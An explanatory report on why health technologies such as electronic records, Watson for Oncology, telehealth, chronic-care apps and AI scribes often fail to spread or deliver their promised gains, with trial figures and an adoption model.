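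The software did better when hospitals used it in place of a second reader. English screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. In a trial of 31,057 women there, published in 2008, one reader with the software found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers without it found 199. One reader with the software recalled 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% for two readers. A service short of radiologists might accept more recalls to save reading time, but American centres usually had only one reader already, so they were paying for help that did not find more cancer. Mammogram software has since improved a great deal, and trials of current versions have given different results.

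### Products that stalled

England tried to introduce electronic health records through a central programme, whereas HITECH later used subsidies. Ministers launched the National Programme for IT in 2002, promising a joined-up electronic record for every NHS patient. Suppliers would build a few standard systems for hospitals to install. In 2011 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the programme could not deliver its central aim, and the government began to dismantle it. Bronsoler and colleagues put its cost at $16 billion.

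The programme did give the NHS a national data network, and hospitals moved from X-ray film to digital images, which doctors could view from different places at the same time. But it failed to spread the shared record. Hospitals later bought their own record systems, and by late 2023 about 90% of English hospital trusts had one, more than a decade after the original target.

IBM's Watson for Oncology spread much less. After its Watson computer won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM chose health care as the computer's first commercial use. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped train the oncology product, which ranked possible treatments based on a cancer patient's details. IBM spent about $4 billion buying health data companies and promoted Watson as a revolution in cancer care, but in 2017 the health news site STAT found that only a few dozen hospitals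 had adopted the product.

Most studies of IBM's Watson for Oncology measured how often it agreed with doctors. At a hospital group in Bengaluru, India, its advice matched that of a panel of specialists in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. Doctors at a Danish hospital agreed with it in about a third of cases and dropped it. Neither figure shows whether following its advice would have helped patients live longer. Even where agreement is high, a hospital gains little from a system that recommends the treatments its doctors already choose. STAT later reported that internal IBM documents recorded unsafe recommendations by the system. In 2022 IBM sold most of its health data business.

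Babylon Health, a London company founded in 2013, combined a chat program that assessed symptoms with video appointments with doctors. In 2018 it announced that its program had scored 81% on questions like those in the exam for British general practitioners, for which the average pass mark was 72%. The company had designed and run the test itself. Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong wrote in *The Lancet* that the test did not show the program would perform as well as doctors with real patients, and that the program might do considerably worse.

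More than 100,000 patients, mostly young adults, joined Babylon's NHS practice in London, and more than two million people registered for its service in Rwanda. But these patients were getting appointments with human clinicians, so the numbers are weak evidence about whether the chat program worked. Babylon went public in 2021 at a valuation of $4.2 billion and collapsed two years later. A buyer paid £500,000 for its British business.

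### Video visits and remote monitoring

Telehealth, meaning care by video or telephone, had been available for decades before 2020, but American insurers paid for little of it. Its supporters expected it to save money by replacing visits to clinics and emergency rooms. In 2017, RAND researchers tested that claim with insurance data from California. They estimated that only 12% of video and phone consultations for coughs, colds and similar illnesses replaced another visit. The other 88% were care patients would otherwise have gone without, and annual spending on these illnesses rose by about $45 per user.

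Then the pandemic closed clinics, and insurers relaxed their telehealth rules. Medicare patients had about 840,000 telehealth visits in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020. Carter Nakamoto and colleagues later compared Medicare patients whose health systems used telehealth heavily with those whose systems used it little. By 2021–22, patients in the heavy-use systems had 2.2% more outpatient visits and their care cost 1.6% more, but they made slightly fewer emergency visits and were a little more likely to keep taking their medicines.

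Those are small benefits at a small cost, a fair result for a service that many patients find easier. Telehealth has also clearly succeeded in particular uses, such as telestroke, in which a specialist who may be hundreds of miles away examines a stroke patient by video and helps the local team decide on treatment. The gains do not reach everyone equally. Bronsoler and colleagues cite a study of private insurance data in which areas with better broadband and patients with higher incomes moved to video more readily.

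Remote monitoring started from a very small base and is spreading more slowly. Patients take their own readings, such as blood pressure or weight, and a connected device sends them to a clinic. Traditional Medicare spent $6.8 million on remote monitoring in 2019 and $194.5 million in 2023 (MedCity News, 2025). It pays up to $1,110 per patient a year, whatever the condition, with no limit on how long monitoring can continue (Peterson Center on Healthcare, *Evolving Remote Monitoring*, 2025).

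Practices have a clear reason to adopt remote monitoring. In a study described in AJMC (2025), practices that did so increased both their Medicare revenue and their outpatient visits.

The evidence on savings is mixed. In a comparison of 5,872 Medicare patients in one remote care programme with 11,449 similar patients outside it, total costs were $1,302 a year lower in the programme, mainly because of fewer hospital admissions. The patients did not join at random, so some of the savings may be due to differences between people who sign up and people who don't.

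### Apps for diabetes, blood pressure, pain and depression

Investors have put tens of billions of dollars into digital programmes for common chronic conditions. The companies selling these programmes produced most of the early studies. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, which a non-profit foundation set up in 2023, provides more independent assessments. It reviews published studies and company submissions rather than running its own trials, rates each type of product against usual care, and models the effect on insurers' spending.

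The Peterson Health Technology Institute assessed diabetes tools first and judged them most harshly. *Digital Diabetes Management Solutions* (2024) covers eight products, most of which combine a glucose meter with an app, reminders and coaching. Users' HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months, fell by 0.23 to 0.60 percentage points more than that of patients in usual care. Doctors generally regard half a point as the smallest difference that matters, and only three of ten comparative studies found a difference that large.

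The products cost more than they saved. For patients with private insurance, monitoring products that send readings to a doctor added $2,002 per patient per year, and those that coach the patient added $484 (Peterson Health Technology Institute). About 4.3% of privately insured people are eligible. If a quarter of those eligible used the monitoring products, an insurer with a million members would have about 10,750 users and spend about $21 million more in the first year.

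Companies called the analysis "flawed", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Diabetes management tools not worth the cost, study finds*. One fair complaint is that the institute rates whole categories, so a better product can get the same poor rating as its rivals. It did single out Virta, which helps patients follow a very low-carbohydrate diet, as promising for people who can keep to the diet. It also thought the tools might help patients with high blood sugar who are just starting insulin. Products have changed since then, and the institute is assessing them again, this time with continuous glucose monitors and the newer weight-loss drugs. Results are due in 2027 (HLTH's *PHTI Launches Digital Diabetes Evaluation Focused on GLP-1s and CGMs* (2026)).

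The effect of digital tools for high blood pressure depended on who acted on the readings. All the products use a connected cuff. Some send the readings to the patient's usual doctor, some coach the patient, and some have a remote team that adjusts the patient's drugs. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Digital Hypertension Management Solutions* (2024) compared each kind with usual care. On average, systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, fell by an extra 1.0 mm Hg with coaching, 3.4 with monitoring by the usual doctor and 7.1 with a remote team. The institute considers an extra fall of 5 mm Hg worthwhile, and recommended wider use of only the products with a remote team.

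The size of the benefit is uncertain because the 7.1 figure averages six studies with differing results. The three observational studies, which account for nearly two-thirds of the patients, found falls of 9.9 to 13.2 mm Hg. The three studies in which researchers assigned the treatment found falls of 9.7, 1.4 and 0.8. Their average is only about 2 mm Hg when weighted by number of patients, as the institute weighted its own average. Usual care in some of the studies also included home monitoring and education, which would narrow the gap. The direction of the finding makes sense, since drugs lower blood pressure and taking a reading does not.

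All three approaches raised spending at first. The institute expects drug management to pay for itself over about ten years by preventing heart attacks and strokes, but nobody has yet followed patients long enough to confirm this. Investors had been more confident in the coaching products. In 2020 the telehealth company Teladoc paid $18.5 billion for Livongo, whose blood pressure programme is one of them. Four years later, all of Teladoc was worth $1.5 billion.

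Several companies sell exercise programmes for back and joint pain in which a physical therapist guides the patient remotely and sensors or a camera track the movements. These programmes improved patients' pain and function about as much as therapy in person (Peterson Health Technology Institute's *PHTI's independent evaluation finds virtual solutions an effective treatment option*). The institute estimates that an insurer would save about $4.4 million per million members if a quarter of patients having therapy for low back pain switched to a programme costing $995 a year. Apps with little input from a therapist also helped, though not enough to replace therapy in person.

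The saving depends on patients using the remote programme instead of seeing a therapist. If its convenience also attracted people who would not otherwise have seen one, as happened with video visits for coughs and colds, the cost of about 4,400 extra users per million members would cancel the saving. Some of those users would benefit, so the extra spending might still be worthwhile.

Programmes for depression also did well. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Virtual Solutions for Depression and Anxiety* (2025) covers 15 products and 130 articles. Among people not in therapy, self-guided programmes reduced scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, by 6.9 points, 3.9 more than in control groups. At about $2 per insured member a month, they saved insurers a little money. Programmes that added a human therapist reduced scores by 7.7 points, though the evidence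 was weaker, and cost insurers about $25 million more a year per million members.

The institute used a more lenient standard for depression than it had for diabetes and blood pressure. It considers a five-point fall on the PHQ-9 meaningful, but measures that fall from each patient's starting score, and people with depression often improve without treatment. The 3.9-point advantage over control groups is therefore the fairer measure of the programmes' effect. It is a real benefit for people who would otherwise get no care, although the studies typically followed patients for only 6 to 12 weeks.

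The Peterson Health Technology Institute found that remote treatment for opioid addiction worked as well as usual care and kept people in treatment for 13 more days over six months. However, it found no clear evidence that remote treatment lowered costs or brought more people into care.

Caroline Pearson, the institute's director, draws on these assessments in *Health Technology's $50 Billion Reality Check* (2026) to argue that digital tools save the most when they replace an existing service instead of adding to it. Replacement in her sense can happen without automation. When a remote therapist takes the place of one in a clinic, for instance, a human may still make every decision. Her evidence is more about money than health. The blood pressure teams she favours add to usual care, and they raise spending for years before they save any money.

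### Promise, spread and result

| Tool | Promise | Spread | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic health records (US) | $81 billion saved a year | Under 10% of hospitals before 2009, 97% by 2014 | Modest, slow gains in care; forecast savings not found |
| Computer-aided detection in mammography | Fewer missed cancers | About three-quarters of US screening by 2008 | No more cancers found; more false alarms in the 2007 study |
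| NHS National Programme for IT | A joined-up record for every patient | Shared record abandoned in 2011; digital imaging succeeded | About $16 billion spent; central aim not met |
| Watson for Oncology | Expert cancer advice anywhere | A few dozen hospitals by 2017 | Agreement with doctors from about 33% to 93%; effect on survival unknown |
| Babylon Health | AI diagnosis as good as a doctor's | Over 100,000 NHS patients; collapsed in 2023 | Company's own exam test only |
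| Telehealth (Medicare) | Fewer visits, lower costs | 840,000 visits in 2019, 52.7 million in 2020 | 1.6% higher spending, slightly fewer emergency visits |
| Remote monitoring (Medicare) | Earlier treatment, fewer admissions | $6.8 million in 2019, $194.5 million in 2023 | Savings in one matched comparison; more revenue and visits for practices |
| Diabetes apps | Better control, lower costs | Millions of US users | HbA1c 0.23–0.60 points lower; higher spending |
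| Blood pressure programmes | Better control | 11 products assessed | 1.0, 3.4 or 7.1 mm Hg lower, depending on who acts |
| Remote physical therapy | Results like therapy in person | Mostly through employers | Similar pain relief; $4.4 million modelled saving per million insured |
| Self-guided depression programmes | Treatment for people without a therapist | Mostly through employers and insurers | 3.9 points better than control on the PHQ-9; small saving |

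## Why useful tools fail to spread in health systems

A tool can help the patients who get it and still never become routine. *Beyond Adoption* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2017) cites a national audit from Norway, where 75% of hospitals had adopted telehealth in principle by 2013, but doctors in the participating specialties held fewer than 1% of outpatient consultations by telehealth.

Diffusion, the spread of a tool from first users to routine use across a health system, takes several steps. Someone buys the tool, clinicians try it and keep using it, managers reorganise work around it, and the organisation either shares the gain or keeps it.

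### Where each step fails

A health system may cancel a tool because it is harder to install than the seller said. FMOL Health, a hospital group in Louisiana, cancelled an AI tool meant to make billing codes easier for doctors before launch for this reason, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*. Greenhalgh and colleagues found that organisations tended to overestimate how many people would use a tool and how much it would save, and that several had budgeted only for the technology.

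Clinicians may try a tool and then drop it. Few clinicians at Christ Hospital Health Network in Cincinnati adopted software that drafted replies to patients' messages. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Why digital health initiatives fail*, the network's chief information officer, Joy Oh, explains that some drafts contained wrong advice or medication errors. The software also did poorly on messages that covered several topics, and its drafts were often too clinical or wordy.

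Too many warnings can have the same effect, because clinicians who see many useless ones may start dismissing warnings unread, a habit called alert fatigue. The lung cancer software is right only once in twelve flags, so a doctor who needs two minutes to check each flag spends 24 minutes finding one real cancer. That may be time well spent, but the same screen also shows warnings about minor drug interactions, and a doctor who learns to click past those may click past the cancer too. The hospital is then paying for software that interrupts its staff and changes nothing, so it has a good reason to switch the software off. Developers can make the software warn less often, but it will then miss more cases. Clinicians can also ignore good advice, as officers in the Kenyan trial did with some of the red alerts.

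Even when clinicians keep using a tool, managers may not change staffing or workflows to match. Sheri Strobel, chief information officer of Chapters Health System in Florida, told Becker's that this is why tools that save each person 15 to 20 minutes a day rarely save money.

Adoption fails when the people who do the extra work don't benefit from it. Philip Bernard of Children's Health in Dallas describes video consultations between rural emergency departments and a specialist hospital, which could let a child stay at the rural hospital. Doctors at both hospitals had an incentive to transfer the child instead, and avoiding a transfer gave them more to think about, so they hardly used the service.

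### A model of partial adoption

Children's Mercy, a hospital in Kansas City, got 88% of its physicians onto a secure messaging system, but the project still fell short. Doctors cannot rely on a system for urgent messages if about one in eight of their colleagues does not use it.

*The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models tools whose main benefit appears only when enough people change how they work. The actors are a large group of doctors and the organisation that employs them. Each doctor can reject the tool, adopt it partially or adopt it genuinely. With an AI scribe, a partial adopter lets the software write the notes and otherwise works as before, while a genuine adopter also reorganises appointments so that the clinic can see more patients. Doctors copy colleagues who are doing better than average, so the most successful choices spread.

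Reorganising alone is unpleasant, since the booking system still runs on the old template and receptionists have to treat the new schedule as an exception. The collective benefit, B, appears only after enough doctors have reorganised, and each genuine adopter receives a share of it, α. Let cG and bG be the cost and the direct personal benefit of genuine adoption, and cP and bP the cost and benefit of partial adoption. Ercole's main condition is

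αB > (cG − cP) + (bP − bG)

For genuine adoption to last, a doctor's share of the collective benefit must be larger than the extra disruption of reorganising plus the personal benefit given up by not settling for partial use. If this condition holds, and partial use alone is not enough to produce the collective benefit, the clinic has two stable outcomes: everyone adopts partially, or everyone adopts genuinely. The outcome depends on how many doctors reorganise at the start. If the condition fails, doctors drift back to partial use even after all of them have reorganised.

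In an invented example, partial use of a scribe saves a doctor 20 minutes a day and takes 5, a net gain of 15. Reorganising saves 15 minutes directly and takes 30, a net loss of 15. The difference between the two is 30 minutes, which is the right-hand side of the condition. If the whole clinic reorganises, the collective benefit is worth 100 minutes per doctor. Genuine adoption can last if doctors receive half of that benefit, or 50 minutes, but not if they receive a fifth, or 20 minutes. In both cases the first doctor to reorganise loses 15 minutes a day while colleagues who stay with partial use gain 15, so nobody wants to go first.

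Ercole calls this the threshold failure and describes three others. One is a failure of trust. A hospital may promise doctors a share of the gain and then keep the whole gain for itself, for example by filling all the saved time with extra patients. In the model, the hospital honours its promise only if it values the future enough, and the bigger the gain, the more it has to value the future. Another failure is cultural. Where partial use is normal, a doctor who reorganises their work is penalised socially for being different.

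Finally, repeated attempts to introduce a tool can fail. The disruption shrinks at a rate δ while enough doctors work in the new way, and Ercole assumes that it never grows back. Meanwhile, doctors adjust their expectations towards the share they actually receive, at a rate λ. Retrying helps only if δ/λ exceeds a critical value, which is higher when the organisation has fallen further short of its promise.

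In the example, a doctor who expects half of the collective benefit will reorganise once colleagues have produced 60% of it (30 out of 50). Suppose a first attempt fails but reduces the disruption from 30 minutes to 24. If doctors now expect a 45% share, the next attempt needs only 53% of the benefit (24 out of 45). If they expect 30%, it needs 80%, and the hospital would have done better not to make the first attempt. This assumes that the disruption never grows back, which is doubtful in hospitals where staff leave and software changes. Attempts that never reach the threshold do not reduce the disruption.

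Ercole claims that the most valuable tools are the hardest to embed, because they need the most reorganisation, tempt the organisation most to keep the gain, and depend most on colleagues. This follows largely from the model's assumptions, which give such tools a higher threshold, more disruption and a smaller share of the gain for each doctor. A larger benefit (B) by itself makes genuine adoption easier. English hospitals' move from film to digital X-rays was valuable and did spread, which suggests that some large gains need less co-operation.

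The model is theoretical, and Ercole has not fitted it to data. Ercole proposes testing whether tools with more value for the whole system have shallower adoption, whatever proportion of doctors have them. Researchers would need to record, for many tools, who uses them and whether appointment lengths, staffing or referral routes changed. They could also test Ercole's recommended remedies, which are fixing the doctors' share in a contract and moving whole teams at once. For the second, a cluster-randomised trial could compare team adoption with the usual offer to individuals.

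### Complexity beyond the doctors

*Beyond Adoption* presents a framework called NASSS, short for nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability. It covers seven domains: the illness, the technology, the technology's value to developers and patients, the people who must adopt it, the organisation, the wider context of law, money and politics, and how all of these adapt over time. Users rate each domain as simple, complicated or complex.

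Greenhalgh and colleagues built the framework from 28 earlier frameworks and six British technology programmes, which they followed for up to three years in more than 20 organisations. Complicated programmes were difficult but possible to implement, while those that were complex in several domains rarely, if ever, became mainstream.

One of the six cases was video consultations, which four clinical services introduced with different results. The services for young adults with diabetes and for cancer surgery eventually held about 20% of follow-up appointments by video. The diabetes service for pregnant women stopped using video because patients usually saw several clinicians and kept their own paper notes, which the clinician on the screen could not read. Another case covered two programs that helped families organise a relative's care. Fewer than five families actively used the one whose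 developer had planned no training or support. More than 1,000 used the other, which came from a charity that advertised it to carers and ran a helpdesk.

These comparisons are good evidence that support and setting matter as much as software. The framework is harder to test, because raters can find complexity in any programme they know has failed. Greenhalgh and colleagues intend it as a guide to discussion rather than a checklist, and they call for more testing. The most informative test would be to rate programmes before they start.

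### Gains that arrive late

A tool may also spread widely yet show little gain for years. In the 1980s the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Cresswell's *Time to rethink how we evaluate digital technologies in healthcare* applies this productivity paradox to the NHS. Productivity often falls just after a hospital installs a large system because staff are learning it while still working in the old way. Gains come slowly, as people redesign their work and find new uses for the system.

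Electronic records partly fit this pattern, as hospitals' results improved only some years after installation. AI may be at the same early stage. The London School of Economics' *Health systems are pouring billions into AI* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives across industries in which 70% of firms used AI and more than 90% reported no measurable effect on productivity.

People can use the paradox to excuse any disappointing result, because a tool that will never bring gains looks the same in its second year as one that will bring them in its sixth. If the gains come from redesigning work, sites that do so should improve sooner than sites that only install the software. New York's nursing homes showed this pattern. Cresswell thinks randomised trials are too slow and expensive for digital tools, at up to £1 million and two years each. But the longer a gain takes to arrive, the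 more other things change in the meantime, and the more researchers need a comparison group.

### Buyers, users and payment

The person who buys a tool is often neither the clinician who uses it nor the patient it affects. The World Economic Forum's *Meaningful Outcomes Determine the Winners of the Health AI Race* (2026), a white paper written with LSE researchers, calls this "value inversion", in which the people furthest from AI's consequences have the most say over what counts as its value. The LSE researchers add that organisations demand less evidence for decisions made at higher levels.

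They draw on expert interviews and do not count the evidence behind large and small purchases, so this is an informed opinion, though a plausible one. England's ten-year health plan commits the NHS to a national rollout of AI scribes, although the evidence that scribes save time is much better than the evidence that they add capacity. Dyrda (2026), in *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren't sold*, reports a similar split inside American hospitals, where senior doctors and nurses say AI spending is outpacing strategy.

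The way clinics are paid pushes buyers in the same direction. Suppose an insurer pays a clinic $100 per visit. A tool that makes room for two more visits a day earns the clinic $200 a day, while a tool that keeps two patients well enough to stay at home loses it $200, though it may do more good. A clinic that receives a fixed sum per patient has the opposite incentive. Unsurprisingly, then, the gains researchers have shown best, according to the LSE, are time saved, billing codes captured and appointments added. These incentives can stall a good tool, and they can just as easily spread one that does little for patients.

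A June 2026 commentary from the National Academy of Medicine argues that hardly any institutions can name the level of performance that would make them reassess an AI system. Some institutions do act on poor results. *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nebraska Medicine ended a trial of AI for its cancer registry when accuracy peaked near 80%.

### Does generative AI spread differently?

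Generative AI, which produces text or other content, might avoid some of these obstacles because it needs less integration with other systems. For example, an AI scribe that drafts visit notes needs a microphone and somewhere to put the note, while software that predicts sepsis needs test results and vital signs from the electronic record in a consistent format.

Hospitals have adopted generative AI quickly. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5% of hospitals used it in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to within a year. In a survey of 2,203 hospitals in 2025, the same researchers found that 77% used it (Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The 77% includes tools that work outside the electronic health record, which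 the earlier study appears to have left out. The closest match is the 61% of hospitals with generative AI built into their records, which is still more than the 56% expected if every hospital that planned to adopt it had done so.

ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology office, reports that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025, compared with 66% in 2023 and 71% in 2024, though the survey questions changed. Among hospitals using generative AI, 85% had a tool from an outside developer, compared with 68% of those using predictive AI. Small, mostly rural "critical access" hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, but the 3-point gap for generative AI could have been due to chance.

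Other results suggest that generative AI depends on a hospital's record system about as much as predictive AI does. Hospitals that used Epic, the leading American record system, were 20 percentage points more likely than others to have generative AI and 21 points more likely to have predictive AI. The type of task seems to matter more than the type of model. Hospitals mostly bought patient chatbots from companies other than their record vendor, but 77% of those using AI to draft patient messages relied only on that vendor.

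The survey also counts a hospital as a user whether one clinic has the tool or every ward does, so it cannot distinguish Ercole's partial adopters from genuine ones. ICT&health's *KPMG* (2026) reports that the consultancy KPMG found only 2% of healthcare organisations had scaled AI. Consultancies sell help with scaling, and the 2% depends heavily on the definition of "scaled", but it is a reminder that the 77% measures only the first step.

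Hospital leaders say they have abandoned AI tools for familiar reasons. Baptist Health South Florida dropped an AI navigator meant to guide patients to the right kind of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and in 90% of cases it suggested urgent or emergency care when better options were available. City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, replaced a commercial documentation tool with its own over security and privacy concerns. Mahaska Health in Iowa stopped trials of add-on AI tools that Epic was likely to duplicate. MUSC Health in South Carolina switched to Epic's tool for handling insurers' refusals before it had started using a smaller company's tool. These are anecdotes from executives willing to discuss them, so they can't be used to estimate how often such tools fail.

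When a hospital drops an add-on because Epic offers the same function, the product has failed but the function may still spread. The hospital also becomes more dependent on one supplier. Qventus, which sells AI to hospitals, surveyed about 60 technology leaders, and 74% called reliance on their health-record vendor an obstacle to their AI plans (Fierce Healthcare's *Reliance on EHR vendors' tech roadmap slows down AI progress* (2026)).

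Danny Lee, chief medical informatics officer at Johns Hopkins Medicine, says scribes have saved real time, but software that drafts messages and sorts inboxes needs so much checking that it saves little. More reliable models should need less checking, which could help message tools spread as scribes have.

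## AI scribes: from minutes saved to patients seen

AI scribes have spread faster than most clinical AI. All the large American health systems in a recent survey had adopted AI for documentation, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026). Scribes are also a good test of the capacity argument, because researchers have measured both the minutes they save and the extra patients doctors then see.

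### From recording to record

An AI scribe captures the conversation through a microphone, often the one in the doctor's phone. Software separates the doctor's voice from the patient's and transcribes the speech. A large language model then rewrites the transcript as a structured note. Some products also draft referrals and letters to patients, as *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* explains. The doctor reads, corrects and signs the note before it goes into the patient's record.

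Errors can enter at every step. With the woman who has had a cough for three weeks, the transcription software may mishear the name of her inhaler or attribute her husband's words to her. The language model may leave out that she coughed up blood, or record a chest examination that never took place because notes about coughs usually contain one.

In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026), clinicians reviewed nearly 13,000 sentences drafted by one scribe and found an invention rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. At that invention rate, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one invention, assuming inventions fall at random.

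A larger audit, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 British and American consultations, some of them scripted, which produced 565 notes. AI models flagged 13,678 possible errors in the notes. The auditors discarded the unimportant ones and had two other models try to refute the rest, which left 618 errors. At least one of these appeared in 31.3% of the notes. Under other counting rules the share ranged from 28% to 97%, so a scribe's error rate means little without the rule used to count errors.

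The largest group of errors was missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines. The companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), reports that two of the three products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a treatment and then withdrew it, but the notes from two products recorded it as given.

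Auditors disagree about how common omissions are. In three earlier audits by people, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors, compared with 23.1% in the audit by Fox and colleagues. Much of the gap may come from how many other kinds of error each team counted. The one earlier study that measured the share of notes with omissions found them in 18% of notes, close to Fox and colleagues' 15.4%. Fox and colleagues work for a company that evaluates AI, so they have an interest in showing that scribes need evaluating. However, their method probably understates omissions, since they found that AI judges do little better than chance at spotting what a note lacks.

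Doctors have the same difficulty. They can see an invented examination on the screen, but they can catch a missing symptom only by remembering it, perhaps eight patients later. Brady (2026) reports in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that mistakes that are hard to detect can lead to lawsuits as well as medical errors. Doctors who type their own notes also leave things out, so an error rate for scribes alone can't show whether records have become worse.

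### Two randomised trials

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product, Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% more with Nabla than in the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). With DAX the difference was 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance.

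The trial compared each scribe with usual care, not with the other, and the two confidence intervals overlap, so this does not show that Nabla is the better product. Doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, Nabla cut note time in them by roughly a third, though doctors may have chosen the visits where they expected it to help most.

The other trial, led from the University of Wisconsin and published in the same issue of *NEJM AI*, followed 66 practitioners at clinics in two US states in a 24-week stepped-wedge design. With the scribe, they spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. They used it for 38% of their notes. Work outside normal hours fell by half an hour a day, but that result was no longer statistically significant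 when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of days. The software's maker did not fund the trial, according to Afshar and Baumann (2026) in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*.

Studies tend to find smaller time savings the closer they come to ordinary practice. In simulated consultations, scribes cut documentation time by 69.1% (*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*). In Singapore, observers timed nine clinicians over 169 real consultations and found a 15% fall, from 5.3 minutes to 4.5 (*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*). Doctors in a simulation use the scribe every time and have no reason to distrust it, whereas many doctors in clinics use it for a minority of patients.

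### Where sixteen minutes went

Both trials were too small to say much about how many patients doctors see. The best evidence comes from a *JAMA* study, published in April 2026, of 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, of whom 1,809 received a scribe. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, compared how the two groups' work changed over time. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on notes and 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record overall. They saw 0.49 more patients a week. (One passage of The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* gives this as a gain per day, which would be several times too large.)

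The gain in visits is relative to the other clinicians. Weekly visits fell in both groups, by about 1.5 among adopters and 1.8 among the others. Adopters' time on notes fell by about seven minutes, while the others' rose by about seven. At four of the five systems, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so the estimates may partly reflect differences between the clinicians who volunteered and those who didn't.

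A doctor who runs four eight-hour clinic days a week and sees each patient for half an hour would save 64 minutes a week, enough for two more visits. Half an extra visit would use about a quarter of that time. But the adopters were less busy, averaging 28.2 visits a week before they got the scribe, which at half an hour each is less than two full clinic days.

Visit counts give a better estimate. The 16 minutes saved are one-thirtieth of eight hours, and one-thirtieth of 28.2 weekly visits is 0.94. If patients filled the scheduled hours, adopters saved enough time for about one more visit a week, however long their visits were, and used roughly half of it for extra visits. If the schedules had gaps, they used a smaller share. Visits rose by 1.7%, against a ceiling of about 3.4% from the 1/(1 − *fs*) formula.

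The same sum gives very different answers for different clinicians. The fourth column below is that calculation, and the others are the study's figures.

| Group | Minutes saved on notes per 8 scheduled hours | Visits a week before adoption | Extra visits the saved time could fit | Extra visits seen (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 16.0 | 28.2 | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.17 to 0.81) |
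| Primary care | 26.9 | 36.3 | 2.0 | 0.18 (−0.47 to 0.83) |
| Medical specialties | 12.5 | 24.8 | 0.6 | 0.67 (0.29 to 1.05) |
| Surgical specialties | 7.0 | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.37 (−0.28 to 1.01) |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 27.6 | 30.7 | 1.8 | 1.94 (0.95 to 2.94) |
| Used the scribe in at least half of visits | 27.3 | 30.2 | 1.7 | 1.02 (0.48 to 1.57) |

Primary care, where the projected shortage of doctors is largest, saved the most time of the three specialty groups but had no clear increase in visits. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants saved about as much time and apparently used all of it for more visits. The confidence intervals are wide, and some of the extra visits may have filled existing gaps in the schedule. Still, the comparison suggests that how a clinic books patients matters at least as much as how many minutes it saves. None of the five systems required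 adopters to book more patients.

Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time checking notes, answering patients' messages and following up test results. These tasks are done in the electronic record, where total time fell by nearly as much as time on notes, so they can account for less than three of the 16 minutes saved. Work outside scheduled hours fell by about three minutes, a change that could be due to chance. Even more time is unexplained in primary care, where 25 of the 27 minutes saved were spent outside the record. Doctors probably spent much of that time with the patients they already had, on phone calls or talking to staff, but the researchers did not measure it.

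Some of the time saved may also be offset by the extra time the next doctor spends reading longer notes. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarises a study in which scribes modestly cut the time clinicians spent writing, while the notes got longer.

Estimates of the time saved still vary widely. The Peterson Health Technology Institute puts the saving at about two hours per doctor a year, citing an article on one group's first year of use. If a visit takes half an hour, the *JAMA* figures come to more than 20 hours a year.

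### Better records or inflated codes?

An AI scribe can pay for itself even if the doctor sees no extra patients. American doctors bill an office visit at one of several levels, and a more complex visit pays more. The note has to justify the level, so a doctor who forgets to write down that she also adjusted a patient's blood pressure drugs may have to bill for a simpler visit. A scribe seldom omits such details.

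Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco compared 698 doctors who adopted AI scribes with 867 who did not. UCSF reports that adopters billed 5.8% more relative value units a week, the units Medicare uses to price doctors' work, but saw 2.8% more patients. About half of the increase therefore came from billing more per visit. Insurers did not deny adopters' claims more often. A. Jay Holmgren, who led the study, says it is unclear how much of the gain is extra care and how much is a change in coding.

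Revenue gains are smaller in academic studies than in companies' marketing. At Medicare rates, the San Francisco gain is worth $3,044 a year per doctor, or about $254 a month, and the *JAMA* study found $167 a month. The Peterson institute cites a health system that earned an extra $1,004 per clinician a month, but that figure comes from a case study of one company's product. Private insurers pay more than Medicare, which would explain some of the gap.

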